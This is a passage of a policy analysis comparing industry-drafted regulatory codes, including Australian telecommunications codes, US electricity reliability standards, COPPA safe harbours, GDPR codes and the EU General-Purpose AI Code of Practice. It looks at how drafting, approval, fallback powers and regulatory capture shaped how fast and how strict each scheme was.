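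*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, argues that they underestimate how many subtle ways interest groups have of exerting influence, and that tripartism is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare, because it gives some of these groups regulatory powers. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that companies can capture or corrupt public-interest groups too, and rely on competition between groups to limit this. That seems optimistic for a technical subject that only two or three organisations understand.

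They also designed the simple version, in which only one group takes part, for enforcing existing rules. They thought a single group would be too narrow a basis for public participation if governments extended that version to writing rules. A code for AI companions, for example, affects children, parents, lonely adults and people who care about privacy, and no one group could speak for all of them.

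### What the model leaves out

Romer and Rosenthal studied a single vote in which the setter knew exactly what voters wanted. They acknowledged that real politics involves uncertainty and repeated decisions, and their 1979 follow-up, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, added uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections. Even a single decision may leave room for bargaining. In experiments reported in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller, 1983), control of the agenda let people bargain with voters but not impose their favourite option. The Australian procedure was closer to this kind of bargaining, since the Commissioner told the associations what was wrong with a draft before she decided on it.

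The regulator has a reason to refuse more often when it will review later codes too. In the illustration, the regulator loses 25 whether it accepts a draft of 55 or refuses it. If refusing would also improve the next code even slightly, it should refuse, and industry would have to draft something stricter than 55 to avoid refusal. However, industry can also build a reputation, by showing that it won't agree to a particular duty whatever the regulator threatens.

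Ayres and Braithwaite draw on a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. Some had enormous powers, such as the Reserve Bank's power to take over banks, and hardly ever used them. The study could not show whether these agencies got better results, but Ayres and Braithwaite suspected that a frightening power makes gentle persuasion work. The effect depends on whether industry believes the regulator would use the power. In 1987 the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal publicly said that gaps in the law made his agency "a toothless tiger", and Ayres and Braithwaite wondered whether broadcasters then took the agency less seriously on everything else.

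The same study found that agencies were more cooperative when they dealt with few companies, in a single industry, through the same inspectors. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that these conditions also encourage capture. Rotating staff reduces the danger, but each new official has to learn the subject and earn the companies' trust.

Companies within an industry also want different things from a code. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) describes a "toughest firm principle", under which the company most hostile to regulation largely determines the result. This fits Reset.Tech's complaint that the least able participant dictates what a code contains. But large companies that already meet a strict standard may welcome it because it burdens smaller rivals. A draft can therefore be too strict in some places and too weak in others, which a scale from 0 to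 100 cannot represent.

Courts matter because they can take away the regulator's fallback power to impose a standard. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) found that polluters generally agree to larger pollution cuts when legislation is more likely to follow if talks fail. Suppose in the illustration that the regulator loses 25 by imposing a standard, and that a court has a one-in-ten chance of striking the standard down, leaving no rules. The regulator would now lose 33 on average by refusing a draft, so it will accept a draft of 47 instead of 55. If the chance is one in two, it would lose 65 on average, and industry can draft 20 again, as if the regulator had no fallback power.

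## What do longer-running approval schemes show about speed, quality and capture?

Under the model, industry should write stronger drafts when the regulator can easily do without them. Four older schemes offer a partial test because they differ in what happens when a draft fails. In Australian telecommunications, the regulator can write a standard. In American electricity, the regulator can demand another draft but cannot write a standard itself. For children's privacy in the United States and data protection in the European Union, a general law binds companies whether or not a regulator has approved a code.

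### Australia's telecommunications code

The Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code covers how phone and internet companies advertise, sell, bill and disconnect their services. The Australian Telecommunications Alliance, the industry association formerly called Communications Alliance, drafts the code for ACMA, the communications regulator, to register. ACMA's *Regulation Impact Statement Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code C628:2012* (2012) explains that ACMA must register a code that passes the tests in the Telecommunications Act. Under the Online Safety Act, the eSafety Commissioner "may" register a code that meets that Act's tests but does not have to. ACMA can write a standard if industry fails to fix a deficient code.

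ACMA registered the first edition, which combined six earlier codes, in May 2008. Complaints to the industry's ombudsman rose so sharply that ACMA opened a public inquiry in April 2010, a month before the association began its own review. In 2010–11 the ombudsman received more than 195,000 new complaints, and those about mobile phones had tripled in three years. ACMA blamed confusing advertisements, unexpectedly large bills and poor handling of complaints. It also estimated that people were losing A$1.48 billion a year by choosing the wrong plan, though it extrapolated this figure from an analysis of British phone bills.

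In September 2011 ACMA formally told the association to fix the code and warned that the regulator might otherwise write a standard itself. The association submitted a new version in February 2012. ACMA thought some problems remained, so the association submitted another version in May, and ACMA registered the code in July. Industry made the changes ACMA wanted once a standard was a real possibility, much as the model predicts.

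It is harder to tell whether the 2012 code helped customers, because complaint numbers evidently depend on much besides the code. Communications Alliance's *Consumer Safeguards Review Part C* (2020) counts the code as a success for co-regulation because complaints to the ombudsman in 2013–14 were the lowest in six years. The ombudsman also gave co-regulation some of the credit. But complaints had begun to fall in 2011–12, before ACMA registered the code. The federal communications department's *Consumer Safeguards Review Part C Choice and Fairness* (2020) reported that complaints had risen again to 167,831 by 2017–18, then fell by 21 per cent the next year. The department thought this drop might reflect better handling of the move to the national broadband network.

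The next full revision was only slightly quicker. ACCAN, the consumer body, says the review began in August 2017, and CommCom's *Development of Consumer Codes* records that ACMA registered the revised code on 1 July 2019.

### The subjects ACMA took away from the code

While industry kept revising its code, government moved some topics into binding standards. By 2020 these covered complaint handling, moving customers to the broadband network and extra identity checks before a mobile number changes companies. Standards on financial hardship and domestic violence followed. As under the Online Safety Act, standards are easier to enforce than codes, because the regulator can seek a penalty without first issuing a direction.

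Communications Alliance argued that standards written by the regulator were often worse than industry codes. Its best example was a 2013 standard on using a phone overseas, which required companies to send customers price alerts. Companies later introduced flat daily rates and travel packs, but they still had to send alerts with prices that did not match what the customer had bought. An association whose members design the plans might have anticipated this problem, or at least fixed it sooner. Communications Alliance conceded that a committee can take longer than a single regulator to draft rules, but it blamed most of the delays on how the process was run and thought they could be fixed.

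The latest attempt to revise the code, which began in May 2023, does not support that optimism. According to iTnews' *Telcos failing consumers, face regulation*, ACMA warned that year that it expected significant progress within six months and that there would otherwise be "compelling evidence" for direct regulation. The association submitted its draft on 19 May 2025, about two years after the revision began.

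| | 2012 edition | 2019 edition | Attempted replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry review begins | May 2010 | August 2017 | May 2023 |
| ACMA's response to the draft | Asked for more changes | Registered the code | Refused it in October 2025 |
| Result | Registered, July 2012 | Registered, July 2019 | ACMA decided in March 2026 to write a standard |
| Months from start to result | 26 | 23 | 34, with no new rules yet |

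ACMA (2025) called the draft "a marked improvement" on the existing code but rejected it over responsible selling, credit checks, disconnections and information about mobile coverage. It gave the association 30 days, the shortest period the law allows, to fix the 2019 code. In iTnews' *ACMA rejects draft consumer code as calls to end self-regulation grow louder*, the association's chief executive, Luke Coleman, said the draft had been through several rounds of consultation and would have substantially improved protection. The ombudsman, Cynthia Gebert, agreed that it made some improvements but said industry had not dealt with her main concerns. She wanted a clear rule against selling people services they do not need, do not understand or cannot afford.

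The association submitted another version on 24 November, according to ACCAN. In March 2026 ACMA (2026) announced that it still had no code it could register and would replace the whole code with a standard. The 2019 code remains in force until the standard begins, so customers have kept their old protections but are still waiting for better ones after almost three years.

By comparison, ACMA's standard on financial hardship took effect in March 2024, less than a year after the 2023 warning. This is the fairest test of the two methods' speed in the four schemes, because the industry, the regulator and the period were the same. It is still imperfect, because the hardship standard covered only one subject and the minister had intervened to get it made.

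### Did industry capture ACMA?

Consumer groups thought ACMA had been far too patient. Fair Call Coalition's *Self-regulation for telcos clearly not working* (2025), a statement by 20 consumer organisations, drew on documents ACCAN obtained under freedom of information law. According to the coalition, ACMA resolved in May 2023 to regulate several subjects directly unless industry made significant progress by the end of the year. In September 2024 ACMA still had serious concerns about the rules on selling, but it let the association continue. By then 22 consumer groups had left the review or were about to.

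The competition regulator, the ACCC, also lost patience before ACMA did. According to Consumer Action Law Centre's *‘The Telco Code has run its course and failed to deliver’*, the ACCC found "fundamental shortcomings" in the draft and urged ACMA to reject it. The ACCC had meanwhile pursued Telstra and Optus for unconscionable selling under general consumer law, which industry had no part in drafting. The resulting penalties, A$50 million and A$100 million, were the largest for the conduct that most worried ACMA's critics.

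This shows that ACMA was slow, but it hardly proves capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The coalition was campaigning for a standard, and it describes the documents as heavily redacted. The Telecommunications Act also requires ACMA to give industry a chance to write a code before it makes a standard. From outside, a regulator carefully following that procedure can look much like one that is reluctant to upset the industry. ACMA eventually refused the draft, which is some evidence against capture, although by then the companies had spent two more years under the weaker code.

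A lack of consultation can't explain the weak draft either. *Improving consumer outcomes through more effective engagement in industry rule-making* (Lee and Wilding, 2020) examined 20 rule-making schemes in Australian communications. It counted 22 ways of involving the public, from surveys to seats on drafting committees, and found that Communications Alliance had used 13 of them, more than any other scheme. Of the laws it compared, only the Telecommunications Act required industry to consult a consumer body.

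Consumer groups once had more influence inside the association. They sat on its board until 2006 and could join as members until 2008–09, and it ran a consumer council until 2009. After that they could still argue in the working committee for changes to a draft, but they could not stop the association from submitting one they opposed. Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism was meant to fill roughly this gap. Lee and Wilding wanted to keep co-regulation, but with stricter conditions for registration and better public involvement.

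Small companies have the opposite worry about ACMA's decision. The Internet Association of Australia fears that a standard will not sufficiently account for how internet providers operate, and it plans to push for one that smaller providers can follow.

### Electricity standards that the regulator cannot write

The American electricity scheme gives industry a stronger formal position. After a blackout in August 2003 cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under that section, an industry-governed body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), drafts mandatory standards for keeping the grid running. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to submit one on a particular subject, but it cannot write one itself.

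Within NERC, a team of specialists drafts a standard and puts it to a vote. The voters come from segments such as transmission owners, generators and large customers, and a draft needs a two-thirds majority, weighted by segment. If it passes, NERC's board adopts it and sends it to FERC. FERC's test for approval, as stated in its *Order RD24-1 Issued*, is whether a standard is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest".

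The scheme started quickly. Within about a year and a half, FERC had set up a reliability office, written its procedures, certified NERC and approved 83 standards. NERC could build on voluntary standards that the industry had run for decades. Although FERC ordered NERC to improve 56 of the standards, it approved them all, so imperfect rules came into force while NERC worked on better ones. The eSafety Commissioner lacked this option and had to choose between accepting a flawed code and leaving a gap.

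FERC can order NERC to improve a standard, but the order achieves little if the voters can reject the improvement. In 2010 FERC said that NERC could object that a directive was misguided or technically unsound, challenge it in court, or offer an alternative that addressed the same concern equally well, but could not treat it as something its members need only consider. NERC then changed its rules so that its board could, in some circumstances, put forward a standard that FERC had ordered and the voters had rejected. The board first used this power in August 2024, for a standard on keeping solar and wind plants connected during grid disturbances.

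So FERC now has something close to a fallback power, but it gained this only after a public dispute, and NERC's board still has to exercise it. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the board's power weakens the voters' position as agenda setter, because voters who reject a strict draft may get a similar one anyway.

### Thirteen years of warnings about cold weather

The cold-weather standard for power plants shows how slow the process can be. Plants in Texas and neighbouring states froze in February 2011, and an official report that year recommended better protection. NERC relied largely on voluntary guidance for the next decade. In February 2021 plants froze again on a much larger scale, and millions of Texans lost power. FERC and NERC published a joint report on the outages that November.

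NERC sent FERC a dedicated standard in October 2022, and FERC approved it in February 2023, two years after the blackout. The standard let a plant's owner declare that a constraint prevented it from meeting the requirements, but FERC thought the definition of a constraint was too vague. FERC also thought the time allowed for compliance, up to five years for some measures, was too long. It emphasised that industry had known about the need to prepare since at least 2011, and told NERC to consider how much time companies had already had (Federal Register, 2024).

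FERC approved a second version in June 2024 and again ordered changes, including clearer criteria for constraints. It approved a third in September 2025. Each version was stricter than the last, and because FERC approved each one while asking for more, companies always had a version to prepare for. But the exemption that FERC disliked in 2023 took another two and a half years to settle.

NERC also had to revise other standards after the 2021 blackout, and FERC's order on emergency operations and day-ahead planning came three years after the event. Only part of the delay can be blamed on industry drafting, because investigators had to establish what had happened and engineers had to work out what old plants could withstand. The decade before 2021 is stronger evidence against the scheme. Industry had a report, NERC had the power to draft a standard and FERC could have ordered one, but there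 was still no mandatory rule.

Official reviews have raised similar concerns. FERC devoted separate parts of a 2010 assessment of NERC to the quality of its proposed standards, the time it took to develop them and the technical capability of its staff. In 2014 FERC was still asking NERC to improve how it developed and periodically reviewed standards. These reviews are not fully independent, because NERC assesses its own performance, most recently for 2019 to 2023, and FERC, which responds to the assessment, shares responsibility for the results.

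Electricity companies share a grid, so one company's failure can black out its neighbours. This gives well-run utilities a reason to vote for strict standards that force careless ones to improve. Most chatbot companies lack that incentive. The shared risk may partly explain why an electorate made up mostly of regulated companies passes standards at all.

### Children's privacy and programmes that police their own customers

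The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts how American websites collect data about children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it through a detailed rule. Private organisations can write their own guidelines, ask the FTC to approve them and then certify companies that follow them. The FTC must decide on an application within 180 days. This is the only one of the four schemes with a firm deadline for the regulator.

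The guidelines must protect children at least as well as the FTC's rule does. That is a much clearer test than "appropriate community safeguards", because the FTC can compare the two texts. Industry also has little reason to submit a weak draft or delay a good one, because the rule still applies to every company if the FTC refuses the guidelines.

Approval creates a safe harbour because, according to the FTC, companies certified by an approved programme count as complying with the rule. The law firm Reed Smith (2022) says that members who follow the guidelines are protected from FTC enforcement under the rule and may display the programme's seal. In return, each programme must review its members every year and have ways to discipline them, such as publishing the action taken, requiring a payment to the US Treasury and referring repeat offenders to the FTC. There were six approved programmes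 in January 2022, including one run by the video game industry's ratings board.

The weak point has been supervision of members, not the drafting of guidelines. In August 2021 the FTC removed a programme run by Aristotle International, which it had approved in 2012. It was the first removal in the scheme's 20 years (Swift, 2021, *US FTC warns of conflicts in removing Aristotle from 'Safe Harbor' program*). The FTC pointed to "a clear conflict of interest" when programmes depend on fees from the companies they police (quoted in MLex, 2021, *Aristotle removed from list of US FTC-Approved children’s privacy self-regulatory programs*). Aristotle's representative disputed the criticism, saying that the company had never intentionally departed from the standards and that FTC staff had never suggested it had (MediaPost, *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program*).

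Programmes seldom expel members either. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called terminations "exceedingly rare", according to IAPP's *Oversight, transparency of COPPA safe harbors debated*. He praised one programme, the Children's Advertising Review Unit, for being willing to discipline members, but noted that details of violations by one member, the games company Miniclip, remained secret. The unit had ended Miniclip's participation in 2015, but the company kept claiming membership for years, and the FTC acted against it in 2020.

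Without published details, outsiders cannot tell whether discipline is rare because members behave well or because programmes are lax. Members might behave well because they chose to join, and a company that intends to break the law may not want an annual inspection. But a programme that expels a member loses its fee, and a company that dislikes a strict programme can move to another. American lawmakers wrote to the programmes about signs that they were "not adequately doing their job", according to Hunton's *U.S. Representatives Request Information from COPPA Safe Harbor Programs*.

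Chopra had proposed several remedies, such as barring programmes from selling extra consulting services to their members and making them send the FTC records of disciplinary action. In 2025 the FTC amended its rule to make programmes publish lists of their members and report more to the agency, but it did not change who pays the programmes. Braithwaite's company-paid inspectors raised the same problem, but he backed them with a threat of criminal liability that the American programmes lack.

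### Europe's slow codes on data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Under Article 40, associations can draft codes that explain how the regulation's general duties apply to their sector. A national data protection authority approves a code that provides "sufficient appropriate safeguards". If the code covers activities in several countries, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, must first give an opinion.

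Three years passed before the authorities approved any EU-wide code. In May 2021 the Belgian authority approved one for cloud computing companies, and the French authority approved another, for cloud infrastructure, shortly afterwards. A third, for companies that help run clinical trials, followed in 2024. National authorities have also approved codes that apply in only one country, such as a Spanish code on advertising in 2020.

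An industry group drafted the Belgian-approved code well before the GDPR, under the previous law and with the European Commission's encouragement. In September 2015 Europe's data protection authorities listed its faults and declined to endorse it. Approval took almost six more years, although part of that time went on adapting the text to the GDPR.

Companies have had little reason to hurry, because an association that spends years on a GDPR code gets some legal clarity and a modest advantage if something goes wrong. Following an approved code can help a company show that it complies, and authorities must take it into account when they set a fine, but it does not protect the company from enforcement. A code for private companies also needs an accredited monitoring body, which members normally have to pay for. American programmes offer companies much more for joining.

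The regulators cannot impose a code if industry fails to produce one, but they do not need to, because the GDPR already binds everyone and they can publish their own guidance on it. The slow approvals therefore do less harm than the gaps in Australia's online safety rules. The small number of codes is also weak evidence of how well European companies protect data.

### Does negotiating a rule save time?

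None of these schemes has a proper comparison group. The best-known attempt to find one concerns negotiated rulemaking, in which an American agency joins companies, public-interest groups and others on a committee that tries to agree on the text of a rule before the agency formally proposes it. The agency must still consult the public and issue the rule itself. Industry therefore has less control than under an approved code, but supporters of both promised faster rules and fewer disputes.

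The legal scholar Cary Coglianese tested those promises in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). He identified 35 negotiated rules that federal agencies had completed by the end of 1996, and looked most closely at those of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a leading user of the procedure. The EPA's negotiated rules took an average of 2.8 years, compared with about 3.0 years for its rules generally in an earlier study, so negotiation saved perhaps three months. Opponents still challenged six of the EPA's twelve negotiated rules in court, or 50 per cent, compared with 26 per cent of its significant rules overall.

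Philip Harter, a lawyer whose work in the early 1980s did much to establish the procedure, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese had included rules that did not really result from a successful negotiation. He also objected that Coglianese had counted long periods when an agency failed to act on a text the committee had already agreed. By Harter's count, negotiation cut the time needed to make a rule by about a third. He also thought the number of lawsuits was misleading, because some raised only minor points or came from parties outside the agreement.

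Coglianese replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001) that Harter had removed slow cases from the negotiated group but not from the ordinary rules. This objection to the method seems right, because ordinary rules also wait months for officials to act, and some also fail. Removing such cases from only one group makes that group look faster.

Much of the dispute is about which period to measure. Suppose a committee agrees on a text in one year and the agency takes two more to issue it. Harter's approach shows that negotiation can be quick, which is useful to know if the agency's delay is avoidable. Coglianese's approach captures the full three years that the people the rule should protect have to wait. For a scheme like Australia's, the full wait is the better measure, because review and redrafting are part of the design.

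With only a dozen EPA rules, a few unusual cases can shift the averages substantially. The agency also chose which rules to negotiate. If it picked rules that looked easy to agree on, they should have been faster than average anyway, and negotiation itself would account for even less of the small time saving that Coglianese found. If it picked the most contentious ones, negotiation may have done better than he found.

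There is better evidence that participants like the procedure. Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein, in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (2000), drew on interviews with people involved in eight negotiated EPA rules and six ordinary ones. The negotiators were generally more satisfied with the process and the rule. This fits Braithwaite's hope that companies would feel more committed to rules they had helped to write. However, participants' satisfaction does not show that a rule protects people who were not involved, and the telecommunications review shows that goodwill can fade when consumer groups conclude that they are not being heard.

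### The four schemes compared

| | Australian telecommunications | US electricity | US children's privacy | EU data protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts? | A trade association | An industry-governed body, by vote | Each private programme | Associations and similar bodies |
| How long did it take? | 23 and 26 months for two revisions; the latest failed after 34 | Two years from the 2021 blackout to a first cold-weather standard, and 31 months more to a third version | The FTC has 180 days to decide | Three years from the GDPR's start to the first EU-wide code |
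| What happened to weak drafts? | ACMA sought changes in 2012 and refused the draft in 2025 | FERC usually approved them and ordered improvements | The test requires at least the rule's level of protection | Authorities declined to endorse the cloud code in 2015 |
| What is the fallback? | A regulator-made standard | An order to draft again | The FTC's own rule | The GDPR itself |
| What does a company gain by following the rules? | It avoids a direction and later penalties | It avoids penalties | It counts as complying with the law | Some evidence of compliance |
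| What did reviews criticise? | Weak protection and slow revision | Slow development of standards | Conflicts of interest and secrecy | Too few codes to judge |

These four schemes differ in many ways, any of which could explain a difference in their results, and no study has assigned sectors to such schemes at random. Electricity companies share technical interests and have long written standards together, while telecommunications companies compete for the same customers and sometimes profit from confusing them. The schemes also differ in the size of the penalties, the number of companies and how easily an outsider can see a breach.

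The evidence on speed is still fairly consistent. None of the schemes reliably produced detailed new rules in under a year, and the electricity scheme, which started fastest, relied on existing standards. The eSafety Commissioner's process took 14 months from notice to registration, which looks quick compared with most of them. Industry's knowledge may well have saved some work, but reaching agreement and redrafting appear to have taken up most of the time saved.

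A regulator's power to impose a standard matters slightly differently from how the model suggests, because having the power is not enough. ACMA had it throughout the latest review but let its own deadline pass, and industry did not produce a draft that ACMA could register. FERC, with less power, got stricter cold-weather rules by approving the ones it was given and immediately ordering further changes. Where a general law already applied, a weak or late code left a much smaller gap for companies to exploit.

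The evidence suggests that capture happens mostly after approval. Refusals and directives are public and critics can read the draft, so a regulator that accepts a weak one has to explain why. After approval, a programme can overlook a paying member's breaches without having to explain itself publicly, and the FTC took 20 years to remove one that did.

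## How were drafting and approval divided in the EU's code for general-purpose AI?

Thirteen independent experts, rather than industry or a regulator, wrote the European Union's main AI code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. AI developers and hundreds of other participants commented, and the European Commission and the member states assessed the result. Each developer chooses whether to sign the code. Unlike the Australian codes, it covers dangerous capabilities, the theft of models and loss of control.

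### What Article 56 provides

The code explains how to meet duties the EU's AI Act already imposes. Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, to document the model, respect copyright law and summarise its training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Their providers must test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 55, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out these duties in four short clauses and does not specify which tests are enough or how much security is "adequate".

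Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to "encourage and facilitate" codes that supply the detail. The office may invite developers to take part, and civil society, academics and others may support the process. The article does not specify who drafts the codes, so the AI Office could have asked developers to write the text, but it appointed experts instead.

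The Commission decides whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the code proved inadequate, the Commission could make common rules instead. It needs the support of a committee of member states to use this fallback power, so it cannot act as independently as Australia's eSafety Commissioner could.

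An amendment in July 2026 left that power in place but removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by a formal act. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new wording, under which the Commission only assesses a code and publishes its assessment. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), justifies the change on the grounds that these codes have limited legal effect and so do not strictly need a formal act of approval.

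### Nine months of drafting

Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Thirteen experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk.

Developers attended the same meetings as everyone else and also had their own workshops. The European Commission held the first workshop under Chatham House rules, which let attendees repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Commission promised to share high-level minutes with all participants.

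The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. According to the European Commission, they received 354 written submissions on the first draft. They had about a month to take these into account and write the second. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the final code was due on 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July. The Commission confirmed the code as adequate on 1 August, the day before the duties in the Act began to apply.

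The whole process took ten months, including about nine for drafting, and was faster than either Australian round. The EU's task was easier in one respect, because the Act already contained the duties and the code only had to explain them. The experts also did not need a trade association's members to agree on a text before submitting it.

The experts did need developers to sign the code. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the experts were the agenda setter, and each developer voted only on whether it would sign. A developer that refused would still have to obey the Act, so the experts could ask for more than if refusal had meant no rules. But a code that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all refused would have been of little use to the Commission. The largest developers therefore had some bargaining power that a university or a charity lacked, even though the experts wrote the code.

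### Two provisions that changed

One dispute was over which risks every developer of a systemic-risk model must assess. The early drafts included large-scale discrimination, along with dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Large developers had pressed for a narrower mandatory list. Civil society groups objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. The members wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, that the drafters were reinterpreting a law that Parliament had already settled.

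The final code is a compromise. It names four risks that every developer must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and assess any they find. Considering discrimination is no longer optional, but a developer can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

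The other dispute was over outside testing. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but does not mention independent evaluators. Safety researchers and campaigners wanted outside testing to be compulsory, while large developers said this went beyond the Act. The third draft required an independent assessment before release unless the model was sufficiently safe, for example because it resembled one that had already passed.

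The final code keeps the requirement and a version of that exception, and adds a second exception. A developer that searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none may go ahead without them if it accounts for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. The code gives a 20-business-day public call as an example of such a search. This exception is reasonable while few organisations can test, for example, whether a frontier model could help someone make biological weapons. But it also gives a developer that dislikes outside testing a reason to set terms that few evaluators would accept.

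The public record seldom shows whose comment led to which change. The chairs had hundreds of submissions to consider, and the rules of the developers' workshops hid who had argued for what. Changes in the Australian codes are easier to trace because of eSafety's letters.

### What the safety and security chapter requires

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. This last chapter contains ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute summarises.

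The most important commitment is to write a safety and security framework, a document that explains how the developer will assess its models and decide whether their risks are acceptable. For each model, the developer then identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm could be, and compares the results with the limits in its own framework. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back, and then assess the risk again.

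Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a model report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The developer must also protect the model from theft, make particular people responsible for managing risk, and report serious incidents. The commitments continue after release, because users may discover abilities that the tests missed.

The chapter prescribes most of these steps but leaves much of the substance to the developer.

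| Subject | What every signatory must do | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Assess the four named risks and look for others | Which other risks its model poses |
| Limits | Define measurable levels of risk and leave a safety margin | Where the levels lie and how wide the margin is |
| Testing | Use state-of-the-art methods and, unless an exception applies, outside evaluators | Which tests to run and whom to hire |
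| Security | Guard against insiders and outside attackers not backed by a state, at least | Which other attackers to plan for, and whether to replace a listed measure with an equivalent |
| Incidents | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | How to prevent a repeat |

Suppose two developers each set a limit on how capable a model can be at cyberattacks before it is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. One sets the limit at breaking into a small company's network unaided, and the other at breaking into a well-defended bank. Both limits are measurable, so both developers have met the code's requirement at this step, even though the second could release a model that the first would hold back. Each developer must justify its choice to the AI Office, but the code contains no common limit that would settle which of them is right.

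This is closer to Braithwaite's scheme than the Australian codes are, because each company writes its own rules. But the company does not have to wait for approval. The AI Office receives the framework and can challenge it.

This flexibility is reasonable because models and testing methods change within months, and a numerical limit written in 2025 might have been obsolete by the time the Commission could enforce it. But it also means that much of the code's strictness depends on documents that the companies write after the public process has ended. A thousand people could comment on the commitment to have a framework, but the limits inside a framework are mostly settled between the developer and the AI Office.

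### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories. Several small companies, including Accexible, have left the list. Most of the large Western developers, including Anthropic, remain. Many of the other signatories do not build models with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how widely the safety chapter applies.

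Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the rest as "overreach", TechInformed reported. xAI must show in some other way that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

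xAI accepted the safety chapter and rejected the others, which is a little surprising because outside testing and limits on release sound more burdensome than paperwork. The safety chapter may have added little to what a frontier developer already did or planned to do, while copyright affects the training data that every developer needs.

### What a signature is worth

A company that signs can rely on the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the AI Office will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, and that they will benefit from "increased trust". The Commission also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to carry out every commitment. Bertuzzi (2025) writes in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller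 fines.

But by the code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Act gives a stronger benefit, a presumption of conformity, to companies that follow a harmonised standard, which Europe's official standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once such a standard exists for general-purpose AI models, companies will no longer be able to rely on the code in the same way. Codes under the GDPR have a similarly modest effect.

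Companies that do not sign have the same duties, but they must tell the AI Office what measures they have taken and how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. The Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The code therefore influences Meta too, because the AI Office is likely to judge Meta's alternative measures against it.

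Signatories can leave at any time, and they can opt out of a chapter if they give up its benefits. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, but it will have to invite companies to sign the new version, so a developer could accept the 2025 code and decline a stricter one in 2027. The Commission's best response would be to set common rules, but it would first have to find the existing code inadequate and win over the member states.

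### Complaints from both sides

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in April 2025 that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and weakened the rules on advanced AI. They based this on interviews and lobbying papers, according to Euronews (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". In June the two groups took a further complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported their claim that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest.

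Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. Most participants last saw a full draft in March, nearly four months before the final text.

Some companies and governments had the opposite complaint. Meta objected to the code, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose it, and the American administration later accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

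The European Commission's replies to both sides were mostly about procedure. It told those worried about access that the minutes were shared, that the working groups were open to all participants, and that the chairs also planned to invite civil society organisations to further discussions. It told those who thought the code went too far that signing was voluntary and that companies could comply by other means.

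Neither reply is fully convincing. Reading the minutes of a meeting is not as good as attending it, though developers know things about their models that nobody else could have told the drafters. The reply that the code is voluntary is stronger in law than in practice, because companies that refuse to sign can expect closer scrutiny. Meta also had a point, since Article 55 does not expressly require outside evaluators. But the article does require testing that reflects "the state of the art", and the experts could reasonably decide that this included independent testing.

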